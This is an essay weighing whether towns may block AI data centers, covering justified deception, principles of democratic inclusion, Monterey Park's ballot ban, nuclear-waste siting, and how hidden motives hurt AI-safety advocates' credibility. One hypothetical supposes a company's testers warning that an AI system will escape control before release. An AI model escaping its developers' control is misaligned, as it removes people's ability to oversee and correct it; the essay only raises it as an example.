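Very few people think deception is always wrong. Kant argued in 1797 that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, but most philosophers since have disagreed. People who hid Jews from the Nazis lied to the police, and hardly anyone thinks they should have told the truth.

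Defenders of emergency deception usually require that the harm be grave and imminent, that the deception be likely to prevent it and go no further than necessary, and that no honest method would work. It also matters who is deceived, because a murderer has no claim to the truth about his victim. In her 1978 book *Lying*, Sissela Bok added a test of publicity, under which the liar must be able to justify the lie publicly to reasonable people.

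Neil only partly meets the first condition. The harm he fears is about as grave as any could be, but it is uncertain, and experts disagree about how soon it might come. He clearly fails the second, since a single refusal will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe. He has honest alternatives, including the acoustics study and a campaign for national legislation. He deceives unpaid board members and neighbors who have done nothing wrong. He would also have trouble defending himself in public, because many people who share his fears would be angry with him.

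An AI emergency could meet the conditions. For example, an engineer might learn at midnight that her company is about to release a system that its own testers say will escape control. Regulators who could stop it will arrive at eight in the morning, and her manager won't listen to her. Few people would blame her if she falsely told him that a cooling pump had failed and the release had to wait until nine. She would be lying to the person responsible for the danger, the lie would probably work, and everyone would know about it by morning. A zoning hearing, though, usually takes place long before the building is ready to train anything, so Neil has months or years to try honest arguments.

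## Whether one town may block infrastructure that affects everyone

Suppose the county board refuses the data center on Joan's road after hearing honest evidence about noise. The fans would have disturbed perhaps a hundred people. The building's demand for power would have affected electricity bills in several states, and the AI models inside it might have helped or harmed anyone in the world. Almost none of those people had a say. People disagree about whether their lack of a say is a good objection to the refusal, and whether it would be an equally good objection to an approval.

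### Four principles for deciding who decides

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces the idea with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This benefits some countries but brings worse storms to others, which have no democratic way to object, and one of them sends soldiers. A data center that trained a dangerous model would raise the same problem, because people everywhere would be exposed to a risk that one county had allowed.

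Who a decision affects depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the affected people before the vote. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin therefore argued for extending the vote to everyone a decision might possibly affect. Fung and Gray summarize his conclusion as giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every such decision.

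The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it could produce odd results. Three residents of one city might have similar stakes in its schools but very different stakes in its zoning, so the city might need a different electorate for each issue. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections.

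One possible fix is to give more votes to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare several ways to do this, including one that makes a person's voting weight proportional to the decision's effect on her. Proportional weighting would still not preserve local control over AI. Suppose each of Joan's hundred neighbors has a stake a million times as large as a stranger's. Together they would have as much voting weight as 100 million strangers, but the world's other 8 billion people could outvote them eighty to one if they agreed.

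The all-subjected principle is narrower, and gives a say only to people who have to obey the law in question. A resident of Joan's county would get a vote on its zoning, but someone in Lagos wouldn't, even if an AI system trained in the county might one day hurt them. This fits existing elections fairly well. Goodin replies that states also claim power over foreigners abroad, for example by prosecuting those who counterfeit their currency, so the principle would extend the vote further than its supporters expect.

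His later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), explains that local electorates once made sense because neighbors affected each other more often, more deeply and in more ways than distant people did. Goodin thinks where people live is no longer a good guide to who should govern together. He is only partly right about data centers, since distance is still an excellent guide to who will hear the noise from their fans.

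Subsidiarity, a principle from Catholic social teaching that the European Union has written into its treaties, leaves each decision to the lowest level of government that can handle it adequately. Under the principle of host consent, nobody should put a burdensome facility in a community that has not agreed to take it.

| Principle | Who decides about noise? | Who decides about regional grid costs? | Who decides about AI's risks and benefits? |
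|---|---|---|---|
| All affected | People within earshot, even across the town line | Customers throughout the grid region | Everyone in the world |
| All subjected | Voters in the town whose ordinance applies | Voters in the states that regulate the utilities | Voters in any country whose laws bind the developer |
| Subsidiarity | The town | State or regional regulators | National governments, or an international body |
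| Host consent | The town | The town can refuse, but can't accept costs for others | The town can refuse, but can't accept risks for others |

Each of these principles gives the people near the building a strong claim to decide about its noise, but none lets the town decide for everyone else whether a company should train a powerful model. Host consent comes closest, because a community that may refuse for any reason may refuse out of fear of AI.

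### Monterey Park's vote

Monterey Park, a city of roughly 62,000 people near Los Angeles, was the first in the United States to ban data centers by popular vote. HMC StratCap, which belongs to the Australian investment company HMC Capital, had proposed a 50-megawatt data center next to a public park. The city imposed a moratorium in late January 2026. On March 4, the council voted 5–0 to put a permanent ban on the June ballot, according to the City of Monterey Park's *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026* (2026). HMC withdrew its application in April, according to The Real Deal's *Monterey Park voters reject data center development* (2026), so the project was no longer pending when residents voted.

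Measure NDC passed by 10,388 votes to 1,372, or 88.3%, according to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Election Statistics*. Early news reports gave 86% because officials were still counting ballots.

The council had already banned data centers by ordinance, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. A later council could have repealed that ordinance, but only another public vote can undo Measure NDC. Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026) reports that Councilmember Jose Sanchez also expected the vote to help in court, because the city could point to the residents' own decision.

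*Big Tech Lost in Monterey Park* (2026), from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, says the project "moved to Australia". It says HMC Capital is redirecting the money to a data center in Sydney, but gives no source. HMC Capital is based in Sydney and was already investing in data centers there, so it might have spent the money there anyway. The report therefore doesn't show that Monterey Park's refusal led to a data center being built in another country.

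The think tank also complains that a consultant from outside the city ran the campaign committee and that its donors included staff of outside advocacy groups. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data center planned for Box Elder County, Utah, similarly claimed that over 90% of the protesters there came from elsewhere. These complaints are hard to reconcile with the argument that a town has no right to ignore outsiders, because if a data center affects people far away, they have good reason to get involved. Outside involvement is also a problem for defenders of local control, because the more a campaign depends on outsiders, the less its victory shows about what residents want.

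### Whether voters' reasons matter

Voters on Measure NDC cast secret ballots and did not have to give reasons, so a resident who feared AI could vote for the ban without misleading anyone. By contrast, officials would normally have needed findings to support refusing HMC a special permit.

The council did give reasons in the ballot question, which asked whether to ban data centers "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates. The question did not mention AI, and the ban covers buildings that store hospital records as well as those that train models. The ballot listed only the five council members as supporters. If they had privately wanted to slow AI, they could have put the ban to a vote to avoid explaining themselves. Nothing suggests that they did, but unlike ordinary voters, campaigners and officials who write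 a measure owe the public honesty about their aims.

Voters may still owe something to the people their vote affects. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a vote is a trust, which the voter must use for the public good, and he opposed the secret ballot partly for that reason. On Mill's view, a Monterey Park voter should have considered the region's need for data centers as well as her own water bill. She could meet that duty without telling anyone what she concluded.

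Voters' reasons also affect what others can learn from the result. The 88% vote on Measure NDC shows that Monterey Park doesn't want data centers, but it shows very little about what residents want Congress to do. A legislator might still take it as a vote against AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, also treats local complaints as mostly an outlet for distrust of AI, technology companies and new construction, but its evidence comes from national polls.

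### The case for a local veto

People who live near a data center would hear its fans every night, while most of the customers who use its AI models would live far away. That gives the town a good claim to refuse the noise or to set a price for accepting it. It doesn't give the town special authority over AI, because an AI catastrophe would harm its residents no more than it would harm people elsewhere.

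Defenders also argue that towns must act because the national government has not. The writer and organizer Astra Taylor and Saul Levin defended the movement in a Guardian essay on May 8, 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor agreed that AI needs democratic governance but said that people need leverage to get it. Ordinary citizens can't pay for access to the president, she argued, but data centers give them "local chokepoints" where they can meet and say no. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* likewise objects that a few private companies have been making decisions too important to leave to them.

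Leverage is a good reason for a town to use a power it already has, but it doesn't show that the town should have that power. The national government has also promoted data-center construction, and an elected government that declines to restrict AI has made a choice, even if an unpopular one. Taylor's argument is more convincing as a defense of protest, because residents who block a project to make Congress pay attention don't have to claim that their town should govern AI.

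A third defense starts from the idea that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their consent. Taken literally, this would forbid most ordinary activities, including driving, which slightly endangers pedestrians. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable rule, under which people may impose risks on each other as part of a fair system that benefits everyone who is exposed. Driving can meet that standard because most people benefit from roads, and laws limit how dangerously anyone may drive. The case that frontier AI meets it is weaker, because the rules are much less developed and a few companies receive a large share of the gains.

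If consent matters because AI could kill people on every continent, one town has no better claim to give or withhold it than any other place. The consent argument therefore supports a national or international decision more than it supports a local veto, unless the town's refusal is the only protection anyone has.

### The case against a local veto

In Econlib's *The NIMBY Prisoner's Dilemma*, Michael Munger argues that towns with a veto over data centers can all end up worse off. Each town wants the benefits of data centers but would rather have them built somewhere else. If every town refuses, nobody gets the benefits. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each town does best by refusing, whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if they all accepted.

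Suppose there are 100 towns. Each data center is worth $1 million a year to every town, wherever it stands, but costs its host $20 million a year in nuisance, even after subtracting the taxes it pays. A town that accepts one loses $19 million a year, so every town refuses. Yet if every town accepted one, each would gain $100 million a year and lose $20 million. The developer could solve the problem by paying the host another $20 million a year, but only if residents would accept money for the nuisance, and many tell pollsters they would not.

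Now suppose each data center also exposes every town to $1.5 million a year in expected harm from AI. It would then do more harm than good even if it were silent, and the towns would do best if they all refused. So the towns are in a prisoner's dilemma only if more AI is good for them overall, which AI-risk activists deny. Munger mentions that some opponents doubt that AI benefits anyone, but he treats this as a "wrinkle" and never incorporates it into his argument.

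His claim that refusals leave everyone short also conflicts with the common objection that refused developers just build elsewhere. In Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, the political scientist Daniel Aldrich describes this as the usual pattern in fights over unpopular facilities. Where developers do build elsewhere, a refusal does very little harm to distant users, though it may do a lot of harm to the next town.

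Munger's complaint about public hearings is also weaker for data centers than for housing. He cites research by the political scientist Katherine Levine Einstein, who found that speakers at housing hearings are older, whiter and wealthier than their neighbors, and that only about 10% to 15% of speakers support the project. Speakers at data-center hearings may be just as unusual, but polls and ballot results suggest that most of their neighbors agree with them.

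#### Outsiders without a vote

People who live outside a town can lose when it blocks a project. Construction unions supported the data center at Monterey Park's council hearings, according to Pacific Research Institute. Many of their members presumably lived elsewhere, so they could speak at the hearings but not vote on the ban.

Courts can protect people outside a town who are affected by its decisions without giving them a vote. In *Associated Home Builders v. City of Livermore* (1976), California's Supreme Court considered a ballot measure that stopped new homes until schools, sewers and water supplies met certain standards. The court held that a land-use rule with significant effects outside the city must be reasonably related to the welfare of the region, not just the city that adopted it. This is a mild version of the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray note that affected people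 can have passive influence when the law makes officials consider their interests. Monterey Park's ban would probably pass the Livermore test because Los Angeles County has many other possible sites, but a ban across a whole region would be harder to defend.

Outsiders endangered by an approval have less protection than those harmed by a refusal. A judge can compare a housing shortage with a city's sewer capacity, but has no settled way to weigh one more data center campus against the danger of AI.

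#### Sending the burden to poorer places

Holly Buck, a professor at the University at Buffalo, opposes a moratorium from the left. Her Jacobin article *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls it a "massive strategic blunder" that would probably concentrate wealth further. She fears that companies would move the environmental harm to places with cheaper labor and weaker government, a concern Democracy Now! raised with Taylor. She wants AI regulated as a public utility instead.

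Rich towns may not account for most refusals. Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) that American opposition seems to be fiercest in lower-income communities, though they give no figures. But wealth may matter more when a town has to defend its refusal. Saline Township, which has about 3,000 people, settled after developers sued, and Schneier and Sanders add that well-funded projects at an advanced stage usually overcome local opposition. So the towns with the fiercest opposition may not be the ones whose refusals last.

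Buck's objection is strongest when a burden moves to people who can't refuse it. Within the United States, giving every town an equally strong veto or setting national limits on noise and pollution would partly answer it, but neither would help people abroad. The LessWrong post makes a related point about AI risk, that chips that can't be housed in America will go to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which its author considers much more dangerous. An activist who wants a local veto for the sake of AI safety has to answer that point, but Joan doesn't have to, because she only wants to sleep.

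#### A patchwork of refusals

Local bans are poor AI policy. Monterey Park bans every data center, while Seattle's moratorium applies only to those above 20 megavolt-amperes of electrical capacity, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. Neither rule depends on what the computers do, so a city could turn away a building that only stores photographs while a company trains a dangerous model in an exempt one.

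Local governments also impose moratoria on renewable energy and battery storage, which *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys alongside those on data centers. Anyone who wants towns to have a stronger veto because of AI should expect some of them to use it on solar farms.

Truth on the Market offers a broader objection based on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no official can gather all the knowledge that prices convey. Developers respond to an expensive grid connection by moving, using less power or building their own supply, and a ban prevents everyone from learning which works best. The article proposes making each data center pay the costs it causes. That is sensible for substations and water pipes but doesn't work for catastrophic risk, because no market sets a price for it and no developer could pay for the damage afterward.

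Few serious defenders of local bans claim that they are enough. The AI Now Institute describes data centers as a collective action problem, since one town's decision can raise bills throughout a utility's territory. Its *Bans and Moratoriums* supports local bans, but the institute also wants a temporary federal moratorium while governments write better rules. Brookings accepts that a pause can be useful, but only if officials spend it gathering data and negotiating with companies and residents.

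### Whether a town may approve what it may not refuse

It seems odd to let a town approve a data center for its own tax revenue but not refuse one for the world's sake. According to the Pacific Research Institute, Loudoun County, Virginia, collects roughly $895 million a year in data-center taxes, nearly as much as its whole operating budget. A county that approves a campus for that revenue may also be exposing billions of people to a risk without paying them or giving them a vote.

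The argument is that a town either may consider a project's effects on the whole world, whether they favor approval or refusal, or should leave all of them to somebody else. The usual reason for telling a town to ignore AI risk is that its officials represent only its residents and know little about AI, which is equally true when they approve a project.

Officials don't apply this rule evenly. The commissioners of Box Elder County voted unanimously to advance O'Leary's 40,000-acre project, citing national security and economic benefits, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. West Virginia's legislature cited competition with China when it stopped local governments from limiting data centers. Seattle Councilmember Debora Juarez gave a global reason for opposing them. She called the city's moratorium "Seattle's position on AI and data centers" and said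 she would halt both entirely if she could, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). If officials may vote for a data center because America needs to beat China, they may also vote against one because they fear what the race will produce.

All three were making or advancing general policy, where officials have wide discretion. A board ruling on a special permit has much less. If the board tells Ruth that her fear of AI is irrelevant, it should also disregard a developer's claim that the project will keep America ahead of China.

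One reply to the symmetry argument is that a permit only allows a building and does not settle the larger question, because Congress can still regulate what happens inside. This would be a good reply if some other body had to examine the danger, as federal regulators do before a nuclear plant operates. But no federal law requires a company to get approval before it trains a frontier model, so the town's permit may be one of the last decisions any government has to make. A refusal does not settle the larger question either, since the developer can apply elsewhere.

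Another reply is that refusing and approving are morally different acts. A refusal restricts what a landowner may do with her property, so it needs a justification that an approval doesn't. But an approval may help someone endanger strangers, while a refusal usually just withholds a benefit the town never owed them, and most people think harming strangers is worse than declining to help them. The first difference counts against refusing and the second against approving, but neither shows that only supporters of a data center may talk about its global effects.

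The most reasonable arrangement is for towns to approve or refuse data centers on local grounds while a national body examines the danger from AI. A town then does nothing wrong by approving a data center campus for its taxes or refusing one for its noise. Without such a body, a town has more reason to consider the danger from AI, though one campus among many changes the risk only slightly and a rejected developer may build in a neighboring town. Those facts weaken the claim that approving a campus is wrong as much as they weaken the case for refusing one.

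A consistent view must also cover communities that want a data center. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for one project with strong local support. The AI Now Institute wants any federal law to let local governments adopt stricter rules, but not looser ones. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect outsiders, but it is harder to justify by appeal to local democracy, because towns would get their way only when they wanted stricter rules. S. 4214, the Senate moratorium bill, would make community approval one of several conditions, so a town's consent would not be enough.

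### Secrecy agreements

A community can't meaningfully consent to a project that its officials have promised not to describe. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. They have some legitimate reasons to want secrecy, since a landowner who learns that Amazon is the buyer may raise the price, and a rival may try to buy the site first.

Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, reports that developers negotiated with county officials near Tucson, Arizona, for more than a year under an agreement not to reveal Amazon's involvement. Residents learned of the data center only weeks before the county voted to rezone the land. She also reports that The Dalles had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Google before its court fight over the company's water use. Ruddock works for an advocacy group that supports moratoria, but Truth on the Market, which opposes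 them, concedes that secrecy has deepened public distrust.

These agreements resemble proxy advocacy in that people take part in a public decision without knowing who wants what. They are worse in one respect, because an official who hides the developer's identity is supposed to be working for the people at the hearing, while Kit, who hides her fear of AI, has no power over them. The secrecy also keeps people from seeing evidence that matters for judging AI risk, including which company will use the building.

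A town could allow confidentiality while the developer buys the land and end it well before the first hearing. By then officials should disclose the company that will use the building, its maximum demand for water and power, and any tax breaks. The developer may still want to protect the layout of its servers, which residents rarely need to know.

### What nuclear waste shows about consent

Governments have spent decades trying to find places for spent nuclear fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The federal law that chose Yucca Mountain, Nevada, failed to provide one, although Munger counts it among remedies that "actually worked" because it took away the state's ability to refuse. Congress made Yucca Mountain the only candidate in 1987 and overrode the Nevada governor's veto in 2002, but the Obama administration abandoned the project after years of resistance from the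 state. No spent fuel has gone there, and the federal government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their waste.

Finland gave local governments an absolute veto. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, agreed to host a nuclear waste repository, and Finland's parliament ratified the decision the next year. The waste company Posiva has since built tunnels there more than 400 meters underground. Sweden also let municipalities refuse, and voters in Storuman and Malå did so in the 1990s. Sweden's waste company then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. One of them, Östhammar, agreed, and the national government approved a repository there in 2022.

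In 2010 Canada began looking for communities willing to host a nuclear waste repository. In 2024 its nuclear waste organization chose a site in northwestern Ontario after both the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to continue. Four years earlier, a power company had dropped its plan for a repository near Lake Huron, meant for waste that was less radioactive, after members of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted against it.

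A power to refuse can make agreement easier, perhaps because people negotiate more calmly when they know they can withdraw. The process was slow, and the willing communities often knew the industry and expected jobs or payments from it. Swedish municipalities also received money from a national waste fund to study the plans independently, which is roughly the opposite of a secrecy agreement.

Consent-based siting still requires deciding who counts as the host. In 2013, two borough councils in Cumbria, England, wanted to continue a search for a nuclear waste repository site, but the county council refused, which ended the search there. In New Mexico, two counties and two cities supported a storage site for spent fuel, but the state passed a law in 2023 to block it. A data center next to a town line would cause the same dispute on a smaller scale.

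Nuclear waste differs from AI in that it already exists, and almost everyone agrees that it has to go somewhere. A country may need only one repository, so it can wait for a willing community. Developers want many data centers, and a single willing county can host a campus that trains models for the whole world. Eurajoki's consent was also not enough by itself, since Finland's parliament and nuclear safety regulator had to agree too. A county can similarly consent to a data center's noise and negotiate over its taxes, but its consent can't replace a safety decision made on behalf of everyone else.

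## What hidden motives cost AI-safety groups, and what openness costs them

Any national decision about AI safety will depend partly on whether legislators and voters believe the people who warn them about AI. Most legislators and voters can't check those warnings, so they have to judge the speaker. An activist who hides her motive in a fight over one data center therefore risks both that fight and people's trust in warnings about AI.

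### How a listener discounts a speaker

Suppose a county board member thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed data center will seriously strain the local water system. A witness then testifies that it will. He believes she would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. In 100 such cases, she would make the claim in 18 of the 20 where it is true and in 8 of the 80 where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 18 of the 26 cases where she makes it, so he should raise his estimate to about 69%.

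Now suppose he learns that she wants to stop every data center, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that she would make the claim whether or not it was true. She would then make it in 19 of the 20 true cases and 44 of the 80 false ones. The claim would be true in 19 of those 63 cases, or about 30%, so her testimony raises his estimate only from 20% to 30%.

More witnesses may not help. Three independent witnesses whom he trusted would raise his confidence above 99%. But if all three belong to one campaign, and the campaign had an even chance of sending them regardless of the facts, his confidence should stay at about 30%.

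He may discount what she says about AI in the same way. Suppose that, before she speaks, he thinks there is a 5% chance that companies are close to losing control of an AI system. If he trusted her as he did at the start, hearing her say so would raise his estimate to about 32%. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she would say it whether or not it was true, his estimate rises only to about 8%.

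He shouldn't apply the discount blindly. If Kit, the invented activist who fears AI but talks about noise, turns out to have been worried about AI all along, that is evidence that her fear is sincere. But he has reason to doubt how carefully she handles evidence when she thinks the cause is important. He has much more reason to doubt Neil, who lied about the water, than Kit, who believed the acoustics study. Both hid their motive, though, and a board member who discovers that may not distinguish between them.

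### What experiments have found

Nobody seems to have run an experiment about activists who make true local arguments because of a hidden fear of AI, though researchers have tested related situations.

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had American students read a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The students found it more persuasive when they thought the speaker had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. When they thought an environmentalist had given the speech to other environmentalists, the students could attribute it to bias. People can dismiss an activist's arguments in the same way if they know the activist opposes all data centers, which is one reason to hide the motive.

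Hiding a sponsor can also work for a while. In 2012, Christopher Weber and colleagues found that campaign advertisements from unknown groups were more persuasive, on average, than those from candidates or well-known interest groups. In 2007, Michael Pfau and colleagues tested corporate front groups whose names concealed their sponsors' interests. The groups' messages shifted opinion in the sponsors' favor, but when participants learned who was behind them, the benefit disappeared and the companies lost credibility. Pfau's study is the closest experimental parallel to Fox Hollow Neighbors, the invented residents' group that an AI-risk foundation created and funded.

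Something similar happened in AI politics in early 2026. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* says that OpenAI had organized a coalition to promote child safety in AI. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that some child-safety groups quit when they realized OpenAI was funding it. They presumably still cared about child safety but no longer wanted to work on it with OpenAI.

Most of the other experiments are about scientists who openly take sides. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by an invented climate scientist, ranging from reporting a finding to recommending a policy. Only a call for more nuclear power plants clearly hurt his credibility. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, also describes evidence that they can support widely accepted measures without losing the public's trust. In *Controversy matters*, another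 experiment from 2017, advocating a solution sometimes raised a scientist's credibility and in one case lowered it. The effect depended partly on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

More recent results are mixed. In the first study in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans compared profiles of two environmental scientists. One was an activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but just as persuasive.

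In the second study, 636 people compared a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again saw the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the activist's whole field less. This supports the idea that one speaker's loss of credibility can spread to a cause. But participants in both studies saw the two profiles one after the other, which probably made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in ordinary life.

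*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that scientists who joined a climate protest were seen as no less credible than scientists who endorsed it. The 2,856 American participants read about a protest against oil and gas drilling in which a scientist endorsed the protest, a scientist joined it, or no scientist appeared. A scientist's involvement didn't make participants more supportive of the activists or less supportive of drilling. Thürmer and colleagues point out that no version included a scientist who neither endorsed nor joined the protest, so the experiment can't show how much credibility scientists lose by taking a side.

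Party politics may damage credibility more than protest does. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a paper on political pressure in economics, cites a 2024 study which found that scholars may lose credibility when they post about politics on social media.

All these scientists were open about their views, so the experiments are better evidence about the harm done by openness than about the harm done by hiding. Openness seems to do fairly little harm. The evidence that exposure does a lot of harm is mainly about companies, which people may already distrust. An AI-safety group might be harmed less, because it isn't trying to make money, or more, because it had claimed to be unusually honest. Participants in experiments also have nothing at stake, and no developer's lawyer is there to remind them of what they have learned.

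### Masley's case for refusing bad arguments

Andy Masley thinks AI-safety groups need an unusually clean record because their main claims sound so extreme. Masley writes that to many people, the idea that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within their lifetimes sounds like science fiction or a trick by technology companies. Someone who has heard a false statistic about water from the same group has an easy excuse to stop thinking about the idea.

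The earlier arithmetic supports him and also shows what a speaker can gain by correcting her own side. Suppose the board member still thinks there is an even chance that the witness says whatever helps her cause. She then volunteers that the data center's average water use will be tiny. If a straightforward speaker would admit this 90% of the time and one who says whatever helps would do so 10% of the time, the chance that she is the second kind falls from 50% to 10%. Her warning about AI would now raise his estimate from 5% to about 20%, instead of 8%. Masley's correction of the water figure in *Empire of AI* can have this effect on readers who know that he fears AI.

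Masley also thinks a movement's arguments affect who joins it. AI safety requires people to make judgments under great uncertainty and change their minds when the evidence changes. Someone recruited with a bad statistic may be unwilling to give it up. He doesn't want to shun people who once believed the water claims, since everyone believes something foolish at some point, but he objects to using those claims for recruitment. He is tired of people mistaking AI safety for part of a recent backlash. He began worrying about AI in 2016, and last year he heard a panelist ask whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon".

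In his most distinctive argument, he divides critics into those who think AI is dangerous because it is capable and those who think it is dangerous because it is stupid. In his experience, environmental complaints push people toward the second view. It is hard to believe both that a single chatbot question wastes a shocking amount of energy and that the chatbot is doing something powerful with that energy. He has met many people who avoided chatbots because they were "so bad for the environment" and so never saw how quickly the models were improving.

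Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes people on the left who dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies that sell it. The article itself argues that the dangers are real.

But Masley's evidence is mostly his own conversations, and polls suggest that many people have both fears. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Gallup found that 71% oppose a data center in their area. If both figures are right, at least 34% of Americans must hold both views. Some of them may not have thought much about what a moderate risk means here, but they don't think AI is harmless.

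### Honesty has not prevented attacks

A reader who admires Masley's approach replied to his post that people spread all kinds of invented claims about effective altruists despite their commitment to honesty. That commitment had made the reader more favorable to the movement, but the reader found it hard to argue that public debate rewards effective altruists for it.

Later attacks support the reader's complaint. Forlini describes a campaign by Trump administration officials in September 2026. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini suggests that the campaign failed, because public worry about AI seems to have grown since it began. The Politico poll can't show whether the attacks caused any of that growth.

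A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) accused the movement of a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI. The article appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, and much of it concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. Wang notes that one of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from a fund set up by the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried. The same person has had an account on the movement's main forum since 2015.

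These connections show that people in a small field know each other and share funders, but not that anybody misled the public about the letter's purpose. The letter plainly asked for a slowdown and named the nonprofits that helped. Wang assembled the case largely from public web pages, donation records and the groups' own disclosures. The groups' openness gave Wang material but also left little to expose. An article revealing that the same funders had secretly set up residents' groups to complain about noise would have been much more damaging.

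Other critics think the movement is too friendly to AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that it is also too willing to hand the future over to AI. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, has accused traditional AI-safety groups of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer. Masley faces similar criticism. He discloses on his website that he works on a grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organization of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who supports effective altruism. A reader joked that this made him a "mouthpiece for your billionaire overlords". The disclosure doesn't stop such remarks, but it lets readers judge how much the money matters.

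### The price of standing apart

AI-safety groups can also lose credibility by refusing to join a popular movement. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argues that people who really expected a catastrophe would accept sacrifices to prevent it. Patients accept chemotherapy even though they lose hair and muscle, and firefighters knock down parts of a building to contain a fire. Hauser suspects that safety advocates who turn down policies that fall short of their ideal may not believe their own warnings.

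A commenter on the forum post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* described the same reaction among ordinary people. According to the commenter, most of them think that if AI might kill everyone, somebody should shut it down, and they distrust anyone who accepts the danger but not the need for a shutdown. Calling data-center bans irrelevant sounds to them like an excuse. This is only the commenter's intuition about crowds, but it is plausible.

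Hauser's comparison is incomplete. Patients accept chemotherapy when they have reason to think it will work, but a safety group may oppose a local ban because it expects the developer to build in the next county. The group still has to explain that, and many listeners will hear only the refusal. Hauser's argument supports sacrificing money, convenience or a preferred policy, but not saying false things, so a group could join the campaign for a moratorium and still refuse to repeat the campaign's worst statistics.

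That is awkward because partners expect each other's support. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill, Ocasio-Cortez said that electric bills for people living near data centers had risen by more than 267% in five years, from $80 to $294 a month. The previous year, Bloomberg had reported a 267% increase in wholesale electricity prices in some places near data centers, not in household bills. A safety group that appeared with her would have had to correct an ally in public or leave her claim uncorrected.

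Transformer also published a reader's case for joining. The reader thinks the populist left trusts Sanders on extinction partly because he takes its concerns about energy bills and jobs seriously, and that people change their minds when they are already working together. The reader therefore wants AI-safety groups to be willing to make trades, but warns that election spending by AI companies destroys this trust. Some progressives who had liked the congressional candidate Alex Bores became neutral once Anthropic started funding him.

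Some people inside AI safety complain about a subtler kind of concealment. Leahy and Gabe wrote that too many people they met wanted AI progress to stop but considered that infeasible. These people publicly asked for something milder and avoided outright lies, but were "tactical" about what they said. The post's title called this lying and cowardice. That goes too far for someone who honestly supports the milder policy as a step forward. But if everyone who wants a halt keeps quiet because nobody else is asking for one, legislators won't learn how many people want it.

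### Accusations of Chinese influence

Data-center opponents have already faced a national campaign alleging that they have hidden backers. In 2026, industry groups told Axios they had catalogued several waves of foreign social media posts. On May 22, a South Asian account asked whether billionaires were "actually insane" for building data centers while laying off workers. A Facebook page called Indiana Life, with 44,000 followers, repeatedly warned of harm to the state but was based in Bangladesh, as was a similar page about Kansas.

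None of this links the posts to China's government, and pages like Indiana Life may just be trying to attract an audience. One of the most alarming posts, from an account in Africa, said a Meta data center in Georgia had left nearby homes without water pressure. Axios notes that the post was based on stories like one in the New York Times.

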